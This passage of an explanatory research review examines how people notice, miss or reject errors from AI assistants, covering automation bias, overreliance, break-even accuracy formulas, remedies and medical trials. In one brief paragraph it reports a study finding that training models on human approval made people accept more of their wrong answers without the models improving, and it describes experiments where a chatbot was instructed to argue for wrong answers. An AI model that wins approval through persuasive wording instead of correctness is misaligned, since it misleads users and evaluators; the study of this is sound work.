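| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

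In most conditions, people could barely tell the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones and strongly tended to accept both. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning users adopt the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

That name may be too strong for the 80% of wrong answers that people accepted in the first study. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind most easily, and people without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. Many of those who accepted a wrong answer would probably have given the same one unaided. People with access to the chatbot solved 31.5% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, counting those on which they didn't consult it. So its mistakes lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points, much less than one would expect from the acceptance rate.

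An estimator also can't use the 20.2% directly as the noticing rate, because people who see a wrong answer half the time have more reason for doubt than people who see one in twenty. Signal detection theory can adjust for this. If users of a more accurate product rejected only 2% of its correct answers, and their sensitivity stayed at 0.62, they would reject only 7.6% of its wrong ones. The 2% is an assumption, but a developer can replace it by measuring how often users discard correct answers.

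### The trial with AI-trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial using a task much closer to professional work than puzzles with trick answers. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual reference sources. Half the physicians had access to the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

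Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

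These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, they differed by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician, a journal's digest of new research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice had no effect on participants who didn't consult it, it lowered the scores of those who did by about 40 points. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, the flawed cases might have made some physicians suspicious of good advice as well.

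Half the advice in the flawed set was wrong, a far higher error rate than those in the previous section. At an error rate of 5%, a loss of 28 points per flawed case would lower the average score by 1.4 points. That estimate could be too low, because physicians who rarely saw an error might check less carefully and lose more points on each flawed case.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A wrong suggestion from a colleague or a textbook may also mislead a physician, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove automation bias. To test for it, researchers could give other physicians identical recommendations but attribute them to a human colleague. Automation bias would be the extra loss of accuracy among physicians told that the recommendations came from ChatGPT.

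Suppose physicians average 85% with correct advice under either label, 60% with wrong advice labelled as ChatGPT's, and 65% with the same wrong advice labelled as a colleague's. Then only 5 of the 25 points lost under the ChatGPT label are due to automation bias. If a group given no advice averaged 75%, 10 of the 25 points would come from missing out on good advice and 15 from the damage done by bad advice.

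The group with no advice is more useful for estimating harm, because it gives the baseline without the assistant. The colleague group matters more for choosing a remedy, because warning people about AI in particular makes less sense if they believe everyone just as readily.

### Noticing, checking and accepting

Most experiments record only what people finally did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on assistants that a company, hospital or employer offers in its own name. It distinguishes three things that studies often merge: skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in its table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two skepticism. The table lists only one study, by Pak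 and colleagues, as measuring sensitivity and response bias.

People can be skeptical and still accept an answer. In Liu and colleagues' survival task, nine participants showed a pattern of pausing for a long time before writing and rewriting a question to the chatbot, which was associated with high overreliance. One participant described arguing with the chatbot and said "it convinced me". Others asked sensible questions, such as how something could work without air on the moon, but they asked the chatbot that had made the mistake. People can also reject a wrong answer without noticing the error, out of general distrust or because the answer is inconvenient.

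If an experiment counts an error as missed only when it changes the participant's decision, its result already combines the noticing rate with part of the chance of acting on the error. An estimator who multiplies that result by a separate chance of acting could count the same step twice and underestimate the harm.

Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of organisations' own assistants, so most of their evidence comes from related settings such as AI search and simulated advice. A familiar brand might make customers less watchful, but almost no one has tested this. No study in the review compared how closely people check different kinds of content, such as prices and opening hours, so an estimator has no good basis yet for giving each kind its own noticing rate.

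### What makes an error hard to notice

Fluent explanations make people more willing to follow an AI system, whether it is right or wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image-recognition system gave a verdict on each photograph and was wrong about two. Some participants saw only the system's verdict and its confidence. Others also read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

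| Change in accuracy after seeing the AI's verdict | Verdict and confidence only | With a language model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict correct | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| Verdict wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

In signal detection terms, this looks more like a greater tendency to accept the system's answers than a better ability to judge them. The explanations rarely described features that weren't in the photograph. More often, they overstated the significance of ambiguous ones. When the system mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. That was a plausible reading of the photograph, and a layperson had no way to know that the asymmetry wasn't decisive. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident than usual.

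Even people whose job is to evaluate answers judge them by how they are written. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators rate several language models' answers over three rounds of increasingly dense tasks. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. As the material became harder to check, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. The study is largely interpretive and doesn't provide a rate at which evaluators noticed errors.

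Confident wording removes one of the few signs of a possible error, and it seems to affect how sure people are of their own answers. In the first study by Shaw and Nave, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% and those without it at 65%, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third study, people were about as confident on puzzles the chatbot got wrong as on those it got right. Asking users whether they are sure is therefore a weak test of whether they have missed an error, though their answers were somewhat more likely to be correct when they felt more confident.

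Citations can make users more or less likely to notice errors. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, while an explanation alone can increase that reliance. But Oliveira and colleagues found that superficially plausible citations helped conceal distortions. Both findings could be true if citations help users who open them and reassure those who don't. In that case, anyone estimating harm would need to know how often users follow the links.

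Time pressure also makes errors harder to catch. When Shaw and Nave's participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that they both rejected and replaced with the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. They also rejected the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often than its wrong ones, but this result is less clear. It could be chance, because the difference between the timed and untimed groups was not statistically significant, and some of the rejections may be puzzles on which people ran out of time.

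### How far expertise protects people

Users can miss an error because they don't know enough to recognize it. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, and wrong AI suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. Columbia DBMI, the lead researcher's university department, calls expertise a "firewall" in its account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

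The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The physicians' task was much harder than the public's. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found more "deferential" participants among the students, meaning people who got no case right when the AI was wrong. But each participant saw only two or three such cases, so a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer would also have fitted the definition.

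A study of mammograms leaves much less room for this problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 images with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The 30% error rate in the last 40 suggestions is again much higher than a product in clinical use should have.

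### Whether better models make errors harder to notice

Two studies from 2024 suggested that the errors of stronger models are harder to catch. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily trained models more often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier ones had avoided the question, and that people checking the answers often overlooked the errors. Wen and colleagues reported that people approved more of a model's wrong answers after developers trained it by rewarding answers that people rate highly, even though the model had not become better at the tasks.

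The newer experiments support part of this. Xu and colleagues show that persuasive wording alone can lower the noticing rate, since the underlying verdicts were equally accurate in every group. But all these experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4V or GPT-4o, which are now old models, and none compared successive generations. In most of the experiments, the researchers also chose the mistakes, so the results can't show whether a better model's own mistakes are subtler.

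The noticing rate could fall for two reasons as assistants improve, and each needs a different test. First, the remaining errors may be harder to recognise, which would lower people's sensitivity. Researchers could measure this by showing people real errors from an old and a new model, mixed with the same proportion of correct answers. Second, people may stop checking because they seldom find errors, which would make them more inclined to accept answers. Researchers could measure this by keeping the errors the same and varying how often they occur, over a period long enough for habits to form, since seven puzzles or 12 photographs are too few for anyone to become complacent.

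Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for types on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a user who had learned to be careful with that type would still have no warning of the other 88.8%. If this holds more widely, users of better models will have fewer rules of thumb for when to be careful.

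### Remedies

General warnings are the easiest remedy to add but the least effective. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular falsehoods. More specific information seems to work better. In a third study, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task.

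Reward and feedback had the largest effect in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Compared with the control group, they rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers (42.3% versus 20.0%) and fewer of its correct ones. Sensitivity rose from 0.31 to 1.22, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few users of a real assistant learn within seconds whether its answer was right.

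Some designs force people to reflect before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 214 people who were reviewing an AI system's plan and draft for a piece of writing. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding mental effort, and doing both tasks was no better. But participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a developer who chose between the designs by user ratings would have picked the less effective one.

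Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to judge each photograph before or after seeing the AI's verdict. Seeing the verdict first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, though this wasn't statistically significant. Among physicians who read the language model's explanations, the share rose by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI calls this a weak point in the physicians' resistance to error, and the researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

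Yet the order made no difference to final accuracy in either group, possibly because the AI was right on most of the images. Extra deference helps on those images and hurts on the few others, so the effects can cancel out. The order might still matter for harm if the errors that people newly accept are more serious than the ones they avoid. It would also matter more with a less accurate system. Judging first also takes time, and it is of little use to someone who consults an assistant because they have no idea of the answer.

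Teaching users to notice more errors does not always lead to more correct decisions, because a user may correctly distrust an answer and still be unable to work out a better one. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, people who had learned a language model's failure patterns did no better at answering questions with its help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that the choice of measure partly explained this result, so they asked people to predict when the model would fail, and found that teaching improved those predictions.

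## Measuring how users' accuracy changes with the assistant's

Most experiments with planted errors fix the assistant's error rate, often at around half, so developers can't use them to estimate how much users would gain from an assistant that made fewer mistakes. Researchers have to vary the assistant's accuracy and measure how users' accuracy changes. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs in social services*, with 125 caseworkers who help people in California apply for food benefits.

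### The caseworker experiment

The caseworkers came from nonprofits and averaged about four years' experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the benefit rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. To make the test difficult, the researchers based the questions on mistakes that government offices often make. Quality-control auditors for the program verified the answers.

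Thirty-one caseworkers answered the questions without a chatbot, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers randomly varied how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, from none to 21, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote both the right and the wrong suggestions, and benefit experts helped choose the most helpful right ones and the most plausible wrong ones. The caseworkers couldn't ask follow-up questions and weren't told which suggestions were right.

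The averages in the second column and the gaps in the last column are calculated from the number of caseworkers who saw each level of accuracy.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Average | Caseworkers | Their accuracy | Gap to chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 31 | 49.0% | – |
| Low (53–73%) | 63.1% | 26 | 57.1% | 6.0 points |
| Medium (80–93%) | 86.7% | 17 | 73.2% | 13.5 points |
| High (96–100%) | 97.9% | 51 | 76.3% | 21.6 points |

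Even a chatbot that got more than a third of the questions wrong raised users' accuracy by 8 points. The median time per question was about 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so the suggestions didn't slow people down.

Afterwards, the caseworkers estimated what share of their chatbot's suggestions had been correct, and their estimates were almost uncorrelated with the true share (0.04). Those with less accurate chatbots didn't agree with the chatbot significantly less often. Caseworkers who had accepted more of the earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next one, which looks more like a personal habit than a judgement about the chatbot.

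### The break-even accuracy

For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a correct suggestion, some saw a wrong one and some saw none. Comparing these groups gives the effect of a single suggestion. Caseworkers answered 38% of these questions correctly on their own, 72.9% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. A correct suggestion therefore added 34.9 points and a wrong one took away 19.5. (The text of the paper puts the loss at 18 points, but its chart and regression table both give 19.5.)

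These figures are enough to predict how well people would do with a chatbot of any accuracy. If q is the share of suggestions that are correct, then

user accuracy = q × accuracy given correct advice + (1 − q) × accuracy given wrong advice

With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, for example, caseworkers should get 0.8 × 72.9% + 0.2 × 18.5%, or 62%, of these 35 questions right. Setting user accuracy equal to what people achieve alone, and solving for q, gives the accuracy at which the assistant neither helps nor hurts:

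break-even q = (accuracy alone − accuracy given wrong advice) ÷ (accuracy given correct advice − accuracy given wrong advice)

| Questions | Alone | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

A chatbot could be wrong four times out of five on hard questions and still help slightly, because people's accuracy without it was already low. On easy questions, it had to be right about four times out of five to avoid making people less accurate.

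The figure for easy questions is uncertain because it rests on only four questions. Gosciak and colleagues also sorted the questions by how well the unaided caseworkers did on them. Some questions will have landed in the easy group partly through lucky guesses, which overstates how well people do on them alone and raises that group's break-even point. Unlucky guesses lower the hard group's break-even point in the same way, so the true break-even points are probably closer together than 17% and 81%. The overall figure of 36% has a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 points either way, based on the paper's standard errors.

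It also applies only to those 35 questions, which were harder than the rest. Fitting a straight line to the caseworkers' scores on the whole test gives a break-even point of about 48%. This is a slight extrapolation, because it is just below the accuracy of the worst chatbot anyone saw.

The threshold varies between experiments. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, as summarised by Wharton Executive Education (2026), people's accuracy rose 25 points when the chatbot they consulted was right and fell 15 points when it was wrong. The chatbot's break-even accuracy is therefore 15 ÷ (15 + 25), or 37.5%. Research on older warning and detection systems put the threshold much higher. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...*, a paper on automated aids, cites a reliability of about 75%, below which people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it. The threshold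 is probably higher for these systems because people do such tasks well unaided, as Skitka's students did in the flight simulation.

People can end up below the threshold. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, participants with access to the advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. They had mostly stopped saying "I don't know", and they felt more confident. The formula misses part of this damage because it counts "I don't know" and a wrong answer as equal failures, even though someone who admits they don't know can still ask.

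In the table, the difference between users' accuracy with a correct suggestion and with a wrong one is nearly the same at every level of difficulty, at 55.7, 56.9 and 54.5 points. Correcting one of the chatbot's errors therefore adds about 0.55 of a right answer on average, whether the question is easy or hard. A developer choosing which errors to fix could reasonably ignore difficulty, at least if all wrong answers do equal harm. Difficulty matters much more to an organisation deciding whether to adopt the chatbot at all, because an error on an easy question reduces right answers by 0.45 compared with having no chatbot, and an error on a hard question by only 0.09. The more harmful errors may be less common, since the models produced fewer usable wrong suggestions for easy questions than for hard ones.

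### When the formula stops working

The formula assumes that a chatbot's overall accuracy doesn't change how people respond to a correct suggestion or to a wrong one. This seems to have been roughly true of the caseworkers. Once the researchers accounted for the question's difficulty and whether the suggestion was right, the chatbot's overall accuracy had no detectable effect on whether the caseworker answered correctly.

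It is less likely to hold when people switch between models that make different kinds of mistakes. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning by chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. The models' average accuracy differed by 25 percentage points when they answered on their own in free text. Users' accuracy differed by only 9 points when they went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 when they tried each question themselves first.

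So each extra point of model accuracy raised these users' accuracy by 0.2 to 0.36 points, compared with about 0.55 for the caseworkers. Chang and colleagues give two reasons. Users phrased their questions ambiguously, which reduced the stronger model's advantage. They also sometimes recognised faulty reasoning, which the weaker model produced more often. In terms of the formula, users' accuracy given correct advice was probably lower than it would have been with ready-made suggestions, and their accuracy given wrong advice may have been higher with the weaker model.

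The caseworkers avoided the first problem because the screen already showed a polished suggestion for the exact question. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment, built by a company called Nava, got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 76% when the researchers asked them without answer options. Anyone applying the caseworker figures to a live product should use the product's accuracy on questions as users phrase them, though even then the result may be optimistic.

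### Correct suggestions that people reject

As the chatbot became more accurate, the gap between its accuracy and the caseworkers' widened. With a perfect chatbot, caseworkers answered only 65% of hard questions correctly. This was three times the unaided group's score, but 35 points below what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". They found that the gap appeared at a chatbot accuracy of about 80% and became pronounced above 90%.

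The gap is well established, but the evidence that gains flatten is weaker. Caseworkers gained 0.68 points for each extra point of chatbot accuracy between the low and medium groups, and only 0.28 between the medium and high groups. But the medium group had just 17 people, and a straight line with a slope of 0.565 fits the individual scores at least as well as the three group averages do. A straight line with a slope below 1 also produces a gap that keeps widening. Improving a chatbot from 90% to 100% would add nearly 6 points to users' accuracy if gains are constant, and about 3 if they flatten.

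On either reading, people's rejection of good advice causes more of their mistakes than bad advice does once the assistant is rarely wrong. The formula predicts that caseworkers with a 95%-accurate chatbot would get 29.8% of the 35 questions wrong. The chatbot's suggestion would have been correct for 25.7 of those 29.8 percentage points and wrong for the other 4.1. Reducing the chatbot's error rate from 5% to 1% would raise the caseworkers' accuracy by about 2 points. Getting them to answer correctly in half the cases where they now reject or overlook a correct suggestion would raise it by about 13.

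An estimate of harm should treat ignoring a correct suggestion differently from following a wrong one. When a caseworker ignores a correct suggestion and gives bad guidance, the client is usually no worse off than without the chatbot. But a remedy for overreliance, such as a general warning, can easily lead caseworkers to ignore more correct suggestions, which is already the much more common mistake.

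It isn't clear why people reject so much good advice. Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust, and propose telling users how accurate the chatbot is or quoting the relevant policy so that they can check its answers. Inattention may also play a role, since 37% of the caseworkers failed a question testing whether they were reading carefully. But those who failed didn't score significantly lower, so inattention can't easily explain the whole gap.

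The problem also occurs with other automated aids. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes people making yes-or-no judgements with an aid that had a sensitivity (d′) of 3. Such an aid is right about 93% of the time if it favours neither answer and both answers are equally common. The aid also gave a certainty level, but people still used it poorly. Their efficiency was close to that of the least efficient strategy the researchers modelled, and much lower than that of pairs of people using each other's opinions.

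### Whether people respond to an assistant's record

The caseworkers' indifference to quality seems to conflict with an experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026). In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

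Seeing more errors reduced participants' use of the tool. Those who had seen an error rate of 10% bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen 30% bid 24 cents, and those who had seen 50% bid 21 cents. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected failures on simple ones to put people off more.

Participants bid less for the tool when its record was worse, but the difference was small. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, it would have been worth an average of 45, 35 and 25 cents to them for the best, middle and worst records. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids dropped by only 6. Participants with the most reliable tool undervalued it the most, much as the caseworkers made the least use of the best chatbots. Some of the caution was reasonable, because participants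 had to write their own instructions for the tool and might have expected to do that badly. Some participants may also have disliked gambling.

The obvious difference between the two studies is feedback. Anthis and colleagues showed participants whether each diagram was right and then gave them a summary of the error rate, while the caseworkers got neither. The studies also measured different things. A bid reflects willingness to use a tool at all, whereas the caseworkers were given the suggestions whether they wanted them or not.

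Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their third experiment, students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had given and felt sure about. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each conversation.

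| Students who switched to the wrong answer in the fifth conversation | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The chatbot's record made a large difference when students got feedback, but when they didn't, the difference was in the opposite direction and small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that feedback explains much of the contrast between the caseworkers and the people bidding on diagrams, because random assignment rules out differences between the groups of students.

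In the first four conversations, the students without feedback accepted true claims more often than false ones, presumably because they knew enough about those questions to judge the arguments. But they didn't carry any lesson over to the fifth. Reliance was high from the first conversation, rather than growing with experience, and fell mainly when students saw evidence of mistakes.

How closely a user's trust follows an assistant's accuracy therefore depends on the task. A programmer whose code won't run learns of the mistake within seconds and may behave like the participants who bid on diagrams. Someone who asks about benefit rules, a diet or a legal deadline may learn of a mistake months later or never, and is more likely to behave like the caseworkers.

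### Whether rare errors make people less watchful

If users check less as errors become rarer, an improvement in accuracy may reduce harm by less than it appears to. The idea has a long history outside AI. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes studies in which human monitors detected fewer signals as the signals became rarer and the watch went on longer. People searching X-rays for weapons or tumours also miss a larger share of them when few images contain one. Automation researchers use "complacency" for a related effect, in which people stop checking a machine that has proved reliable.

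Fatigue and boredom partly explain why people miss errors on long watches, but signal detection theory gives a reason why even a fully alert person would miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. Suppose a user can tell wrong answers from right ones with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, and considers missing an error as bad as rejecting a correct answer. If half the answers are wrong, the best threshold for doubt catches 77% of the errors. If only 5% are wrong, most suspicions would be false alarms, and the best threshold catches 11%. With 5% still wrong, if missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the same user should be more suspicious and catch 63%. Some of what looks like complacency may therefore be a sensible response to rare errors by people who underestimate the harm a missed one would do.

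The caseworker experiment provides one test of whether a long run of correct suggestions from a language model makes people less watchful. Gosciak and colleagues placed the wrong suggestions so that caseworkers with a 98%-accurate chatbot met their only error at question 43 or 44, after more than 40 correct suggestions. Any such effect should have appeared there, but people showed no significant difference in how often they accepted wrong suggestions, whether errors were rare or common in that part of the test. The comparison is weak, because the 96–100% groups saw only 49 of the 583 wrong suggestions in the whole experiment. The caseworkers also couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was, so they couldn't have known that its errors were rare.

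When people get feedback, a clean record makes them easier to mislead. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned the right answer after every conversation. If the chatbot had been right in all four earlier conversations, 96% of students accepted a false claim in the fifth. If it had been right in two of the four, 71% did. These groups had only 24 and 21 students, and the questions were ones they had felt unsure about, but the third experiment supports the same conclusion with questions on which students felt confident. Although feedback protects people from a bad assistant, it made these students more likely to be misled by a good one's first mistake. Among students whose chatbot had always been right, 67% of those who had received feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

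In a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, participants accepted the chatbot's final claim 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Half of these claims were true, so the figures measure general trust rather than failure to notice errors. Acceptance of human advisers' claims was only slightly higher after a perfect record (51%) than after a mixed one (45%).

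Experiments have shown that people become more likely to accept a language model's next false claim when they can see that it has a good record. They haven't shown that people keep getting less watchful as the error rate drops from 5% to 1%, the range that matters for current products. Four conversations are also a very short history compared with months of daily use.

Even if users keep becoming less watchful, the share of errors they catch now limits how much harm this can do. Users who already miss 80% of errors can at worst start missing all of them, which would raise the number of unnoticed errors by a quarter if the assistant made as many errors as before. Any improvement that removes more than a fifth of the assistant's errors would therefore still reduce the number that go unnoticed. But if users who catch 90% of errors stopped checking altogether, the assistant would have to make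 a tenth as many errors to keep the number of unnoticed ones the same. Complacency is thus a bigger danger among experts who check carefully than among people who catch few mistakes.

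## Following advice through to decisions and care

Most experiments with AI assistants end when the participant gives an answer. In ordinary life, the answer leads to a decision, such as whether to go to hospital, and the decision affects someone's health or money. A few trials, mostly in medicine, have followed advice that far. Their results often differ from what the assistant's test scores or experts' opinions of its written advice would suggest.

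### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what they would do from five actions, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

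The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or relied on what they already knew.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users', so if the chatbot users succeeded 34% of the time, the control group succeeded about 48% of the time.

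The choice of action matters more for estimating harm, since someone with a bad headache can go to hospital without knowing its cause. The models alone chose the best action 56.3% of the time. Every group of chatbot users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the control group. An estimator who assumed that people would follow the models' advice would have predicted about 13 more correct decisions per 100, but this gain didn't appear. The chatbots didn't detectably worsen these decisions either. Most participants chose the wrong action and tended to underestimate the urgency, with or without a chatbot.

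The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might check the advice more carefully or be too frightened to. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones would probably choose the best action more often when tested alone. But these models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so a lack of medical knowledge explains very little of the shortfall in naming conditions. A newer model might help users more if it asked about missing symptoms or gave clearer advice, but we can't tell that from the older models' scores.

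### Two places where correct answers were lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the relevant conditions had disappeared. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions in each final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
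| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

The first loss occurred because users left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients by Hampton and colleagues. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with their final diagnosis.

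Details that patients include can also mislead a model. In the disputed test of ChatGPT Health, the assistant's advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends had played down the symptoms.

The models caused some of the first loss. Two users in the Oxford trial described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

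The second loss occurred because users didn't take up correct suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have produced about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. If they had listed every condition the chatbot mentioned, they would have named at least one relevant condition about 69% of the time, but their lists would also have contained more wrong ones.

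### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would give the same result as the trial with 1,298 people. The first used 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model correctly answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a scenario's conditions, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on that scenario.

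They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the best action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their answers were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated scores wouldn't fix this, because the scenarios that simulated patients found hard weren't reliably the ones real people found hard. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing an action, real people did only 2 or 3 points better, with a wide margin of error. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions showed no relationship.

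### How much of the gap a better test could close

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the Oxford data to divide the fall from 95% to 34% into three steps. They first gave the models the participants' own wording in a single message, instead of the doctors' complete description. They then looked at what the models said in full conversations, and finally at what the participants concluded. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the success rate after each step as a share of the rate before it.

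| | Relevant condition named | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' description, model alone | 95% | – | – |
| Participants' wording, one message | 83% | 12 | 87% |
| Full conversation | 64% | 19 | 77% |
| Participant's final answer | 34% | 30 | 53% |

The 64% is slightly lower than Bean and colleagues' own counts, which ranged from 66% to 73% depending on the model.

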